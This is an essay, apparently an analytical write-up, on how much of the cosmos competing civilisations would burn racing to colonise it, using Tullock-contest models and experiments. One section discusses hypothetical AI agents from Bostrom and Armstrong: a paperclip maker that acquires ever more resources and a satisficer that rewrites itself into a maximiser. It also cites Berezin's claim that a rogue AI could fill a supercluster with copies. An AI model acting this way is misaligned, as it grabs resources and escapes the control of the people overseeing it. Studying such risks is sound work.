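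A group that wants to settle a whole sphere of targets doesn't need that speed for all of them. Sandberg has the probes bound for nearer targets travel more slowly, so that all arrive at once, and uses the energy saved for the farthest ones. He calculates that even when the farthest probes approach the speed of light, 27% of the launch mass can still be probes, with γ averaging 3.7. This step seems to contain a slip, because his energy formula gives 42% and an average γ of about 2.4 (own calculation). On either figure, the group uses more than half of its launch mass to accelerate the probes.

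But the launch mass can be tiny compared with what the probes will claim. One solar system's worth of matter could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes, at γ = 3.7, to each of the 10²² stars within reach (own calculation; Sandberg's figure is ten times lower, but doesn't follow from his other numbers). Sandberg also considers γ = 100 million, at which collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang start to produce particles of matter and antimatter. To gather the energy for this, a civilisation would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as for γ = 2. If γ = 2 takes one solar system, γ = 100 million takes 100 million solar systems, or about one in 100 trillion of the stars within reach.

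Even a race with a very large r can consume little if speed has a limit that competitors can reach with few resources. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would use a very small share of the resources it could reach, and that his analysis does not support the idea that settling space must waste significant resources.

In the model, competition hurts the weaker side more than it depletes the cosmos. When each side can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources sends probes of the same mass to the same places, only faster, and wins them all. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets with fewer, faster probes, but the stronger one could copy that and still arrive first, though it would have to give up some of its other targets for a time. The weaker side's best hope is secrecy or an unpredictable choice of targets. A weaker side does much better in Wei Dai's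 contest. If one of his two players had only a tenth of a galaxy, it would spend all of it and still win almost a third of the prize (own calculation).

### When numbers count for more than speed

Once both sides' probes have reached the maximum speed, using more resources can't make them arrive earlier. Sandberg suggests that launching a probe might then be like buying a lottery ticket, which wins if the rival's craft fails on the way or arrives slightly late. He names this as one of two situations in which it could be rational to use any amount of resources on probes.

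If every probe is equally likely to arrive first, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the probes, which is Wei Dai's formula with r = 1. The two models predict different amounts of waste mainly because they describe different stages of a race. A contest that is initially decided by speed could later be decided by the number of probes each side has.

The other situation is a journey so dangerous that almost no probes survive. Sandberg finds that most routes are either safe enough to need few probes or so dangerous that they need absurd numbers, because losses compound with distance. On a safe route where each probe has an even chance of surviving, ten probes give a 99.9% chance that at least one arrives, and an eleventh adds almost nothing. But on a dangerous route where success is still unlikely, doubling the number of probes nearly doubles the chance of success, so r is again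 close to 1.

War could have the same effect. In Sandberg's model, nobody fights over a system after the first landing, because he assumes that invasion is never worthwhile. Without that assumption, a fleet's size might decide who keeps a system as well as who reaches it. How strongly size would affect the outcome is unknown, and r could be above or below 1. Neither Wei Dai nor Ord models such battles. If an early settler can hold off a much larger fleet, a late attacker gains little by sending more ships, and r is small for that attacker.

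Even at r = 1, colonists can burn only the resources they already hold, so a new colony with one star cannot burn a quarter of a galaxy on probes. Wei Dai's 25% therefore applies best to established neighbours competing for territory about as large as their own, as in his scenario of colonies in the middle with fresh targets in range.

### What would settle the value of r

Nobody has measured r or derived it from engineering. Greenblatt's view implies a value close to zero, and Wei Dai's game assumes 1. Choosing between them requires knowing how heavy a fast craft has to be and how quickly colonists can gather the resources for it.

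The faster a probe travels, the heavier it must be to survive hitting dust. Sandberg assumes that a probe can survive a dust grain only if the energy of the impact is less than the energy that holds the probe's material together. A 30-gram probe made of something as strong as diamond could then survive a 2.5-microgram grain only at speeds below about 13% of light speed. To survive the same grain, the probe would have to weigh 21 kilograms at 99% of light speed and 73 kilograms at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would therefore take 12 times the energy, instead of the 3.5 times needed if the probe's weight stayed the same (own calculation). Even so, sending one 21-kilogram probe to each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach would take only about ten minutes of the Sun's output.

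Nobody knows how large the worst grain will be. For a flight through the whole plane of the Milky Way, Sandberg expects its diameter to be between 7,000 and 20 million times that of a typical grain met over a distance equal to that between the Earth and the Sun. A grain at the top of that range has more than 20 billion times the mass of one at the bottom, and the required mass of the probe varies in proportion (own calculation).

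Gas is also a hazard, because at these speeds it strikes the craft like a beam of radiation. Interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at γ = 12, or about 0.997 of light speed. A rod one metre long with a one-square-centimetre front could reach γ = 96 before getting that hot. The craft's shape may therefore affect its speed limit as much as its material does.

Deceleration could make an even bigger difference. A craft that brakes with its own engine has to carry the fuel from the start, and the amount depends on the engine's exhaust speed. The table applies Sandberg's braking formula to a 30-gram payload, with one craft for each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. It assumes perfect launchers and no losses on the way (own calculation).

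| Braking engine | Sunlight needed at 0.99 of light speed | Sunlight needed at 0.999 of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect photon rocket, whose exhaust is light | 12 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | about 120 years | about 7 million years |

With photon rockets, extra speed takes so little energy that rivals would soon reach the limit set by dust and heat. With fusion rockets, one star would need 7 million years to supply the energy for a speed upgrade that saves 9 million years on a journey of a billion light years, and on shorter journeys the upgrade would not be worth the wait. Colonists might avoid the fuel problem by braking against thin gas with a magnetic sail, or by letting cosmic expansion slow the craft on very long flights.

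The remaining unknown is how fast colonists can extract a star's energy. Sandberg shows why this matters with a race to a target 200 light years away. One group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to get there in 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years if it left directly, but it can first take over nearby stars, use their resources for a faster launch, and arrive after 214 years. This works only if it gathers resources for between about 7 and 40 years. If building the equipment to harvest a star takes 40 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, the plan fails over 200 light years, but the delay would hardly matter over millions of light years.

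Collecting starlight may be quick to begin, but it uses up a star's mass slowly. In ten billion years, a star like the Sun turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light (own calculation). Colonists with no other source of energy could use all of that light in the race and still leave almost all of the mass untouched. To burn a large part of the mass, they would need something like the microscopic black holes that Olson describes, and these would have to release much of the energy before the nearby targets are gone. If such machines take billions of years to consume a star, most of it will outlast the race even if r is high. If they take only thousands of years, colonists could use the energy from each galaxy they win to compete for the next.

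## What changes when some competitors can have enough?

In the races and contests described so far, every competitor wants as much as it can get. A civilisation that could have enough has no reason to fight for more than it needs, and in Wei Dai's contest, one such player can cut the waste by more than three-quarters. But resources beyond what such a civilisation needs are worth nothing to it, so it also loses nothing by using them up. If it fears losing what it has, it may burn resources that an insatiable civilisation would have kept.

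### What counts as having enough

A satiable civilisation's utility from holding resources x is

u(x) = min(x, s)

where s is its satiation point. If s is 0.6 galaxies, then holding 0.3 is worth 0.3 to it, holding 0.6 is worth 0.6, and holding a thousand galaxies is still worth 0.6.

Other kinds of limited appetite look similar but behave differently. With diminishing returns, each extra galaxy is worth less than the last, but the total may have no ceiling. Under logarithmic utility, for example, every doubling is worth the same, so going from one galaxy to two is as good as going from a million to two million. Utility can also approach a ceiling without ever reaching it. If x galaxies have utility x/(x + 1), nine are worth 0.9, ninety-nine are worth 0.99, and no number is worth 1.

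Neither of these would reduce burning in Wei Dai's contest. Players in it know exactly how much they will get for any amount they spend, and a player that always prefers more to less makes the same choices however little it values the extra. Two players with logarithmic utility would burn half a galaxy between them, the same amount as two players with linear utility (own calculation).

Diminishing returns matter when the outcome is uncertain, because they make an agent risk-averse, so it prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) says that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. A satiable civilisation is risk-averse only about gambles that could take it past its satiation point, s. If s is 0.6, it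 is indifferent between 0.3 for certain and an even chance of 0.6 or nothing, but it prefers 0.6 for certain to an even chance of 1.2 or nothing.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, describes how an agent chooses rather than what it prefers. A satisficer accepts an option that is good enough, even if it would prefer another.

A civilisation with modest needs may still be insatiable. Suppose it needs only as much power as the Sun gives off, but wants to last as long as possible. If it can turn mass completely into energy, each extra solar mass keeps it going for another 15 trillion years (own calculation), so it always has a use for more mass. Likewise, a civilisation of satiable citizens is insatiable if it thinks more citizens are always better.

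### A satiable player in the galaxy contest

Suppose player A is satiable and player B is not. Each starts with half a galaxy and spends from it to win a share of a second galaxy, as in the previous section. Several levels of spending may leave A with enough, so assume for now that it picks the lowest.

If A's satiation point is 0.5 or less, it already has enough and spends nothing. B can then take the whole second galaxy by spending only a millionth of a galaxy, which leaves it with just under 1.5. If B also spent nothing, the two would split the second galaxy and B would end up with 1. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because B would do better to halve any positive amount it spends, but if it spends nothing it loses half the second galaxy. If spending comes in units, such as single probes, there is an equilibrium in which B sends exactly one.

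If A needs more than it has, it must compete. When A spends a, B's best reply is to spend √a − a. Their total spending is then √a, so A wins a fraction a/√a = √a of the galaxy, for a net gain of √a − a. With s at 0.6, A needs a net gain of 0.1, so it spends about 0.013. B spends 0.10, bringing the total to 0.113 galaxies, compared with 0.5 for two insatiable players. The table shows other cases (own calculation).

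| A's satiation point | A spends | B spends | Total burned | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.50 | almost 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.076 | 0.20 | 0.276 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If A's appetite is above 0.75, A behaves like an insatiable player. It wants to gain more than 0.25, but √a − a is never larger than that, so A never gets enough. Just below 0.75, a slightly smaller appetite has a large effect. At 0.7, A gives up only 0.05 of what it would have had by fighting for everything, while the total burned falls by 45% and B gets all of the benefit.

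A single satiable player makes much less difference when there are many players. Ten insatiable players who start with a tenth of a galaxy each together burn 0.9 galaxies competing for another galaxy. If one is satisfied with what it has and drops out, the other nine still burn 0.89 in total. If five drop out, the remaining five want to burn more than they own, so they burn everything they have, which is 0.5 galaxies (own calculation).

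Two satiable players can avoid burning any resources. If each wants at most one galaxy, an even split gives both enough, and neither gains by spending when the other spends nothing. But if both satiation points are above 0.75 galaxies, fighting is also an equilibrium. A player that expects the other to spend 0.25 does best to spend 0.25 too, and both end up with 0.75, which is less than either wants.

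These results depend on the assumption that a satiable player spends as little as it can. With s at 0.6 and B spending 0.10, A has enough whether it spends 0.013 or its whole half galaxy, so its utility is the same either way. If A spent the whole half galaxy, B would respond by spending about 0.21, and A would end up with 0.71, which is still enough. This is also an equilibrium, and it uses up 0.71 galaxies, more than two insatiable players would (own calculation).

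### Spending a surplus on defence

A satiable civilisation might have reason to spend more than the minimum if it could lose what it has. Suppose it needs 0.1 galaxies, holds 0.5, and has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it spends x on defence, the chance falls to

0.1 × exp(−10x)

so each 0.07 galaxies of spending halves the risk. The first 0.4 galaxies are worth nothing to it, so it spends all of them and cuts the risk from 10% to about 0.2%. It has used up 0.4 galaxies to save an average of 0.01 (own calculation).

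A civilisation with linear utility would spend nothing on defence in the same position. Spending 0.01 would lower the risk to about 9%, which would save it less than 0.005 on average. But the spending would also reduce what it could expect to keep by about 0.009, allowing for the chance that it would have lost the 0.01 anyway.

The difference grows with wealth. If each civilisation held ten galaxies, the linear one would spend about 0.23 galaxies on defence and the satiable one 9.9. The satiable one would spend this much even though the first half galaxy had already brought the risk below one in a thousand (own calculation).

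This extreme result holds only if the surplus is worth exactly nothing. If the satiable civilisation valued resources beyond its needs even a hundredth as much as those it needs, it would spend about 0.3 of its ten galaxies on defence instead of 9.9 (own calculation). Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar effect of wealth on public policy. A planner who cares only a little about animals may allow factory farming in a poor society, but will discourage it once society is rich enough. For the same reason, a civilisation that has all it needs and cares slightly about its neighbours might leave its surplus to them.

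Defence also doesn't destroy everything it uses. Much of the matter in a shield or an idle fleet would still be there if the danger passed, although the energy used to build and move it would be gone.

### Modest goals and unlimited acquisition

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical artificial agent that maximises expected utility and whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check helps less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

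Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the same argument about an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. He calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, as Grace (2014) explains in the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12*. The agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, leaving less for everyone else.

The paperclip maker is satiable in the sense used here, because it gains nothing from a 33rd paperclip. But it can always slightly raise the probability that it has the first 32, so it behaves like the civilisation that uses 9.9 of its ten galaxies for defence. It also has reason to seek more resources than it holds, if expansion takes as few resources as Bostrom expects. A satiable agent that already had enough might therefore still compete for the second galaxy, to use it for more checks and stronger defences, at least within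 Olson's signalling limit.

Impatience would not necessarily stop such an agent from launching probes. Bostrom points out that if it discounts the future at a constant rate, it discounts the resources spent on a probe launched 100 million years from now by the same factor as the value of what the probe will bring in. Grace notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive. A short horizon differs from discounting because returns beyond it count for nothing.

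Bostrom's argument is about an agent that faces no serious rivals and gives up nothing relevant by acquiring more resources. He says acquiring more may not be worthwhile among competitors of similar power, for instance if they have already claimed everything within reach. More generally, he thinks the possibility of powerful rivals complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

Armstrong (2011) reached a similar conclusion about satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is an agent that always prefers more paperclips but is content once the expected number reaches a target. If the target were nine, the agent would stop once it was 90% sure it had made ten. Armstrong argues that if the agent can rewrite itself, the easiest way to reach its target may be to become a maximiser, because a maximiser always does at least as well on average.

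Armstrong's post mentions a commenter's example in which a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it refuses those, it gets ten. The satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, so it expects an average of nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

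This argument does not apply to a satiable agent. If utility stops rising at nine paperclips, nine and ten are equally good, and the agent has no reason to change. Other commenters traced the difference to where the limit s is applied. Armstrong's satisficer uses min(E[x], s), which limits the average outcome, so a very good result can make up for a bad one. A satiable agent uses E[min(x, s)], which limits each outcome before averaging, so anything above s counts only as s. Suppose each agent has half a galaxy and needs 0.6, and is offered a 60% chance of one galaxy and a 40% chance of nothing. The satisficer would accept. The satiable agent would value the gamble at only 0.36 and keep its half galaxy. Armstrong replied that a satiable agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

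Another comment on the post describes a problem for both kinds of agent. The easiest way to get enough may be to build machines that gather resources, and these may keep going after the agent is satisfied. A satiable civilisation that sent out self-copying probes with no way to stop them could take as much of the cosmos as an insatiable one.

### Why having enough might keep the peace

Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition that could defeat it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, similarly argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that rivals with diminishing returns will have much less reason to fight over shares if total resources are about to grow a thousandfold. Half of the new total would make each of them vastly better off, and trying to take 90% would risk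 a conflict in which they could lose that gain. He adds that some desires are satiable, which makes extra resources worth even less.

Logarithmic utility alone does not give Drexler this result, because going from 50% to 90% of the total always multiplies a holding by 1.8, which adds the same utility however large the total is. Drexler acknowledges that the formula doesn't match how people feel. Most people earning $100,000 a year would care more about doubling their income than about getting $200 million a year instead of $100 million.

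The risk of conflict gives his argument a firmer basis. Suppose two rivals each hold half of current resources, and the total is about to grow. Each can accept an even split of the larger total or try to take 90% of it. A rival whose attempt fails keeps only what it holds now. The table shows the minimum probability of success that makes the attempt worthwhile (own calculation).

| Utility | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
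|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% |
| Satiable at four times the present holding | 29% | never worth making |

Whether satiation prevents conflict depends partly on how much there is for each competitor. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives the satiable rival far more than it needs, so it has no reason to fight. But an even split leaves it short if the total grows by only half, and it is then as willing to fight as a rival with linear utility.

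Drexler also relies on what he calls defensive stability, where one side's resources need not threaten another's security, even if they hold very unequal amounts. He thinks this is achievable and says it is central to the outcomes he hopes for, but he does not argue for it in detail. He accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem however abundant resources are.

A related claim is that risk-averse civilisations may hide instead of competing, because expansion would reveal them to anyone stronger. Suppose a civilisation can safely keep half a galaxy by hiding, while expanding would give it an equal chance of ending up with ten galaxies or being destroyed. It expands if its utility is linear, because it would get five galaxies on average, but hides if its satiation point is below one galaxy. Hiding could even be a Nash equilibrium if every civilisation is cautious enough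 and expects to be attacked if it reveals itself. Nobody would then burn resources in a race, although most starlight would go to waste. But hiding works only against rivals who have to find their targets. Rivals who take every galaxy in their path, as in the expansion models above, would reach hidden civilisations too.

### Whether the satiable civilisation is secure

Because a satiable civilisation gains nothing from its surplus itself, it can either reduce waste or add to it, depending on whether it is secure at its satiation point. If it has a chance p of losing everything, one more unit of defence is worth s times the resulting fall in p, and it gives up nothing it values until the surplus runs out. If nobody can threaten it, or if a small amount of defence makes it as safe as it can be, it has no reason to use any remaining surplus. If more defence always helps a little, it uses the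 whole surplus on defence.

Two satiable civilisations that threaten each other can waste more than two insatiable ones. Suppose each holds 0.5 galaxies but needs only 0.1, and each one's chance of losing everything is 20% multiplied by the other's share of their combined military spending. Each can reduce its own risk by spending more and has no other use for its surplus of 0.4, so it spends the entire surplus. Together they spend 0.8 galaxies, but each still faces a 10% risk, the same as if both had spent an equal, tiny amount. Two insatiable civilisations with linear utility would spend only about 0.026 galaxies each, roughly one-fifteenth as much (own calculation).

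Established civilisations might be fairly secure, since Hanson and Sandberg both give defenders a large advantage over invaders. If they are right, a satiable civilisation would have little to fear from its neighbours once it had enough.

But Bostrom's paperclip maker would not stop even if it were safe from its neighbours, because it uses its surplus to guard against its own mistakes. It would stop only if further checks no longer helped or if it had another use for the resources, even one it valued only slightly.

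## What changes when some competitors burn without optimising?

A satiable civilisation that burns its surplus on defence does so for a reason, and would stop if the danger passed. Other competitors might burn resources for no reason, and nothing their rivals do will change how much they burn. In Wei Dai's contest, one such competitor can raise or lower the total waste, depending on how much it spends. It makes the biggest difference in races where rational civilisations would burn almost nothing.

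### What makes an agent incoherent

An incoherent agent might have circular preferences, preferring galaxy A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen to a civilisation even if all its citizens are consistent. Suppose it has three factions of equal size, which rank the galaxies ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the citizens then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a government that always follows the majority has circular preferences.

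An agent may also reverse its plans without learning anything new. For example, it may now prefer three galaxies in two billion years to two galaxies in one billion, but choose the two once the first billion years have passed. An agent that discounts the future at a constant rate ranks the two offers the same way at both dates, however impatient it is.

Some behaviour is incoherent because it is not the best reply to any belief about what rivals will do. In Wei Dai's contest, a civilisation that wants to end up with as much as possible should never spend more than 0.25 galaxies. If it spends 0.4, it would have done better by spending 0.25, whatever its rival spent.

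A civilisation that spends heavily may still be coherent, though, because it may have different preferences. A locust, for example, values expansion itself and spends whatever resources speed up its expansion. Suppose a locust values each galaxy it wins twice as much as one it already holds. Against a rational player with ordinary preferences, it spends 0.44 galaxies and the other player spends 0.22. The locust still responds to its rival, and would cut its spending to 0.24 if the other player spent only 0.04 (own calculation).

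A civilisation can also be mistaken without being incoherent. Wei Dai's game is what economists call a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models players who overrate their own ability but otherwise choose sensibly. Together, these players can spend more than the prize is worth, and they can deter rational players from entering. Mistakes can therefore be as wasteful as incoherence, but a mistaken player would change its behaviour if it learned the truth.

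A burner uses up resources at a rate that nothing influences. One could call it coherent by inventing a goal for it, such as using up exactly half a galaxy, but it would play the same way. Burners are the easiest case of incoherence to calculate. Other incoherent agents, such as those with circular preferences, might react to their rivals in complicated ways.

### A rival that always spends the same

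Suppose a burner replaces one of the two players in Wei Dai's contest. The burner starts with half a galaxy and spends a fixed amount b on colonising the second galaxy. The rational player's best reply is to spend √b − b, so together they burn √b (own calculation).

| Burner spends | Rational player spends | Total burned | Rational player ends with | Burner ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 0.66 |
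| 0.10 | 0.216 | 0.316 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.207 | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.707 |

The rational player spends more as the burner's spending, b, rises to 0.25 and less after that, because each extra unit then wins too little of the galaxy. But it doesn't cut back nearly enough to offset the burner's extra spending. When b goes from 0.25 to 0.5, the rational player spends only 0.043 galaxies less, so the total burned rises by 0.207. The rational player's final holdings fall from 0.75 to 0.586.

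A burner that spends less than 0.25 galaxies spends less than a rational player would in its place, and the contest is less wasteful than one between two rational players. If the burner spends 0.04, for example, the total burned is 0.2 galaxies instead of 0.5.

A burner's spending could also vary at random. If it spends 0.1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, it still averages 0.25, but a rational player who knows only the odds would spend about 0.22 in response. Among many players, one burner hardly matters. If ten players start with a tenth of a galaxy each and one burns everything it has, the total burned rises from 0.900 to 0.901 galaxies, because each of the other nine was already burning almost as much (own calculation).

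These figures are for r = 1, as in Wei Dai's game. At r = 0.01, where spending has almost no effect on the shares, two rational players burn only 0.25% of the two galaxies. If a burner that spends half a galaxy replaces one of them, the total rises to about 25% (own calculation). That spending wins the burner only an extra 1.3% of the second galaxy compared with an even split. Greenblatt's reasons for expecting little waste therefore apply to civilisations that stop spending when it no longer helps them, which a burner does not do. Still, a burner can't use up a star faster than its machines can extract the energy.

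### Destroying the prize instead of claiming it

A burner might destroy resources without trying to own them, for example by wrecking part of the second galaxy before anyone can settle it. Rational players then have less to fight over. When two of them compete, each spends a quarter of the prize's value. If a burner from outside the contest destroys 40% of the galaxy, each spends 0.15 instead of 0.25 and ends up with 0.65 instead of 0.75.

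The burner destroys 0.4 galaxies, but the players save 0.2 by racing less, so the total loss rises from 0.5 galaxies to 0.7. They save this only if they know about the destruction in advance. If they find out after burning 0.25 each, the total loss is 0.9 and they end up with 0.55 each (own calculation).

By the same arithmetic, the players have a rather weak motive to stop the burner. Each would gain only 0.1 galaxies if the prize stayed whole, because they would burn half of the extra resources competing for them. So a player acting alone would give up at most 0.1 galaxies to save 0.4 (own calculation).

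### Is one bad actor enough?

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argues that the first life to reach the stars destroys everyone else without meaning to. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they have had plenty of time to spread. Berezin assumes that all life grows, whether or not it is intelligent. He says that life spreading at the speed of light would need at least 100,000 years to fill the galaxy and 500 million to fill its supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains it.

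He doesn't suppose that the expanding life is hostile, only that it may destroy others without noticing, as a construction crew might an anthill. Even if its members take care to avoid this, their self-copying probes will probably do it anyway. Because we exist, nobody can have expanded through here before us, so he concludes that we are probably the first and will probably be the last.

Berezin adds that "it only takes one bad actor" to ruin any restraint, and that nobody can prevent such an actor from appearing. One rogue AI could fill the supercluster with copies of itself. He offers no model to support this claim.

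The claim is plausible for a bad actor with a long head start. If nobody else sets out for 500 million years, the first to expand can take the whole supercluster. But a careful civilisation with the same head start could take it too, so the outcome depends as much on when a civilisation sets out as on what kind of civilisation it is.

Without a head start, a single burner captures little. In Olson's model, where territory depends on numbers and the cube of speed, one burner among a hundred equally fast civilisations would get about 1% of the space. To get half, it would have to be about 4.6 times as fast as the others, which is impossible if the others travel at more than 22% of light speed (own calculation). If holding a galaxy takes far fewer resources than invading it, the burner also could not easily take what others have already settled.

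One actor could be enough if the destruction spread by itself. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, would spread this way, and no defence would stop it. Self-copying machines that attacked settled systems would be less extreme, because the settlers might fight them off.

In 1981, the physicist Frank Tipler concluded that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist, because they would have spread everywhere. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that intelligent species would foresee the danger, restrain themselves, and try to destroy any life that did not. Berezin thinks restraint is much harder than they hoped. The calculation above gives his view some support, because civilisations that police a burner gain only part of what they save.

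Berezin's next paper, *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019), is hard to reconcile with the idea of an unstoppable bad actor. He claims that every civilisation of more than one agent has an internal limit to its growth. The richest agent eventually owns nearly everything and stores its wealth in a compact sphere, the shape with the least surface to defend. Once the sphere is massive enough, it collapses into a black hole. He says self-copying probes face the same problem, so they should not be able to fill a supercluster either. He leaves open what would happen to a civilisation with only one agent, which a rogue AI might be.

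Berezin's argument that resources end up with a single owner depends on his growth formula, in which larger holdings earn more than proportionally larger returns. Under this formula, an agent that started 1% behind the leader would have only 37% as much after 100 rounds. With proportional returns, it would stay 1% behind (own calculation). He says a civilisation could escape collapse if it were forced to keep spending whatever it gathers, but the only feasible cause he can think of is war with another civilisation.

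### Would incoherent agents soon lose their resources?

Perhaps incoherent agents would not last long enough to matter. The usual argument for this is the money pump. A civilisation that prefers galaxy A to galaxy B, B to C, and C to A might give up 1% of its remaining resources for each swap. After three swaps, it has the galaxy it started with and about 3% fewer resources, and after 69 it has lost half of them (own calculation). Any rival that noticed could keep trading until the civilisation had almost nothing left.

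People often support this argument with coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Critics object that the theorems do not show that every agent whose preferences fail those conditions wastes resources. That conclusion also requires assuming that the agent accepts each trade it likes without considering where the trades lead. An agent with circular preferences could refuse the first swap because it foresaw the rest. It could also remember what it had given up and refuse to spend resources getting it back. Either policy would prevent the repeated losses without making the agent's preferences consistent.

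A burner is safer still from money pumps, because it responds to no offers.

Distance also limits how much rational civilisations can take from incoherent ones through trade. A trade takes at least two messages, an offer and a reply, even if the payment travels with the reply at the speed of light. Cosmic expansion limits the combined distance that all messages between two civilisations can travel to about 16.6 billion light years. Two civilisations a billion light years apart can therefore complete at most eight trades. If each trade took 1% of the incoherent civilisation's remaining resources, it would lose less than 8% in total (own calculation).

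The delay does not protect against nearby traders. Colonies ten light years apart could complete 69 trades in under 1,400 years, a short time compared with the 400,000 years that Hanson-style colonists might take to cross a galaxy. A distant exploiter could also send an automated trader to operate near its victim, but the exploiter would then have to guard the proceeds there or ship them home.

A burner could still ruin itself by overspending, depending on how much its spending wins. In Wei Dai's contest, any burner that spends more than 0.25 galaxies ends up richer than its rational rival, as the table shows. At r = 0.01, where extra spending is nearly useless, a burner that spends its half galaxy ends up with 0.51 galaxies and the rational player with 0.98 (own calculation). The burner does the most additional damage under these conditions, but it also falls behind fastest.

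Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* for any number n of players who share a prize in proportion to what they spend. One nth of the prize is the only level of spending that guarantees a player will do at least as well as the average of its rivals, whatever the rivals do. With two players, that level is half the prize, so a burner that happened to spend 0.5 galaxies could waste a great deal and never fall behind its rival.

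A coherent civilisation that cared only about being ahead would also burn this amount against another like itself. Two of them would burn the whole first galaxy, twice as much as two civilisations that cared only about their own holdings would.

### What people do in laboratory contests

People who play Tullock contests for money usually spend more than rational players would. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments. In the earliest, from 1989, pairs of people competed for $8, and the equilibrium was for each to spend $2. People spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of the 30 experiments, and the median excess was 72%.

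Wei Dai's contest has only two players, and overspending is lower in small groups. Sheremeta's statistical fit to the 30 experiments gives expected overspending of about 22% for two players who each have a budget equal to the prize. If civilisations overspent by the same proportion, each would spend 0.305 galaxies instead of 0.25, and together they would burn about 30% of the two galaxies instead of 25% (own calculation).

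Budgets limit how much players can overspend by mistake. Someone who doesn't understand the game and picks an amount at random will overspend on average only if their budget is more than twice the equilibrium amount. In one four-player experiment with an equilibrium of 22.5, people with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. In Wei Dai's contest, a player that spent a random amount between nothing and its entire half galaxy would spend 0.25 on average, which is the equilibrium amount. If it owned a whole galaxy, it would spend 0.5 on average (own calculation).

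But richer players do not always spend more. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam gave people low, medium or high budgets while keeping the equilibrium the same. People with medium budgets spent the most.

Wrong guesses about rivals cannot explain the overspending. In a two-player contest, a player's best reply is never more than a quarter of the prize, whatever they expect the other to do. But in *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests* (Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss, 2014), pairs of students competed for a prize of 16 units, and 60% of their choices were above 4. Only 7% were exactly 4, about as many as random choice would produce.

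Masiliunas and colleagues then replaced one player with a computer that, like a burner, spent a fixed amount, which they announced beforehand. When spending bought a chance of winning the whole prize, people gave the best reply 22.5% of the time. When it bought a share of the prize instead, they did so 65% of the time, and only 16% of choices were above 4. Sharing the prize did not help when people had to guess how much a human opponent would spend, as 63% of choices were then above 4.

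Masiliunas and colleagues conclude that people erred mainly because the game was difficult. A civilisation that can cross between galaxies should find the arithmetic easy, and a contest over many galaxies is closer to sharing a prize than to a lottery. Such errors are therefore a weak reason to expect advanced civilisations to use too many resources competing, at least when they can predict their rivals.

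Some people may also enjoy winning for its own sake. In another experiment that Sheremeta describes, more than 40% of participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Those who spent more on the worthless prize also tended to spend more on real ones. People with such preferences resemble locusts more than burners, and better arithmetic would not change what they want. But some participants may have spent money only because the experimenter asked them to enter an amount.

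People also respond badly to spending they can see. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, ran three-player contests with 333 students for a prize of 240 points. When all three chose at once, they spent an average of 84.9 points each instead of the predicted 53.3, so their total spending exceeded the prize. In another version, players chose in turn and saw what earlier players had spent. In theory, the first should spend heavily and the others should spend less. The table shows the results.

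| Order of choice | Predicted spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86 | 64 |
| Second | 63 | 62 |
| Third | 40 | 80 |

Nelson and Ryvkin suggest that the first players learned to hold back because later players tended to match earlier ones, out of fairness or retaliation. Players spent 206 points in total, compared with 255 when everyone chose at once. A burner would not learn to hold back. If a rival matched its 0.5 galaxies instead of replying with 0.207, the two would burn the whole first galaxy.

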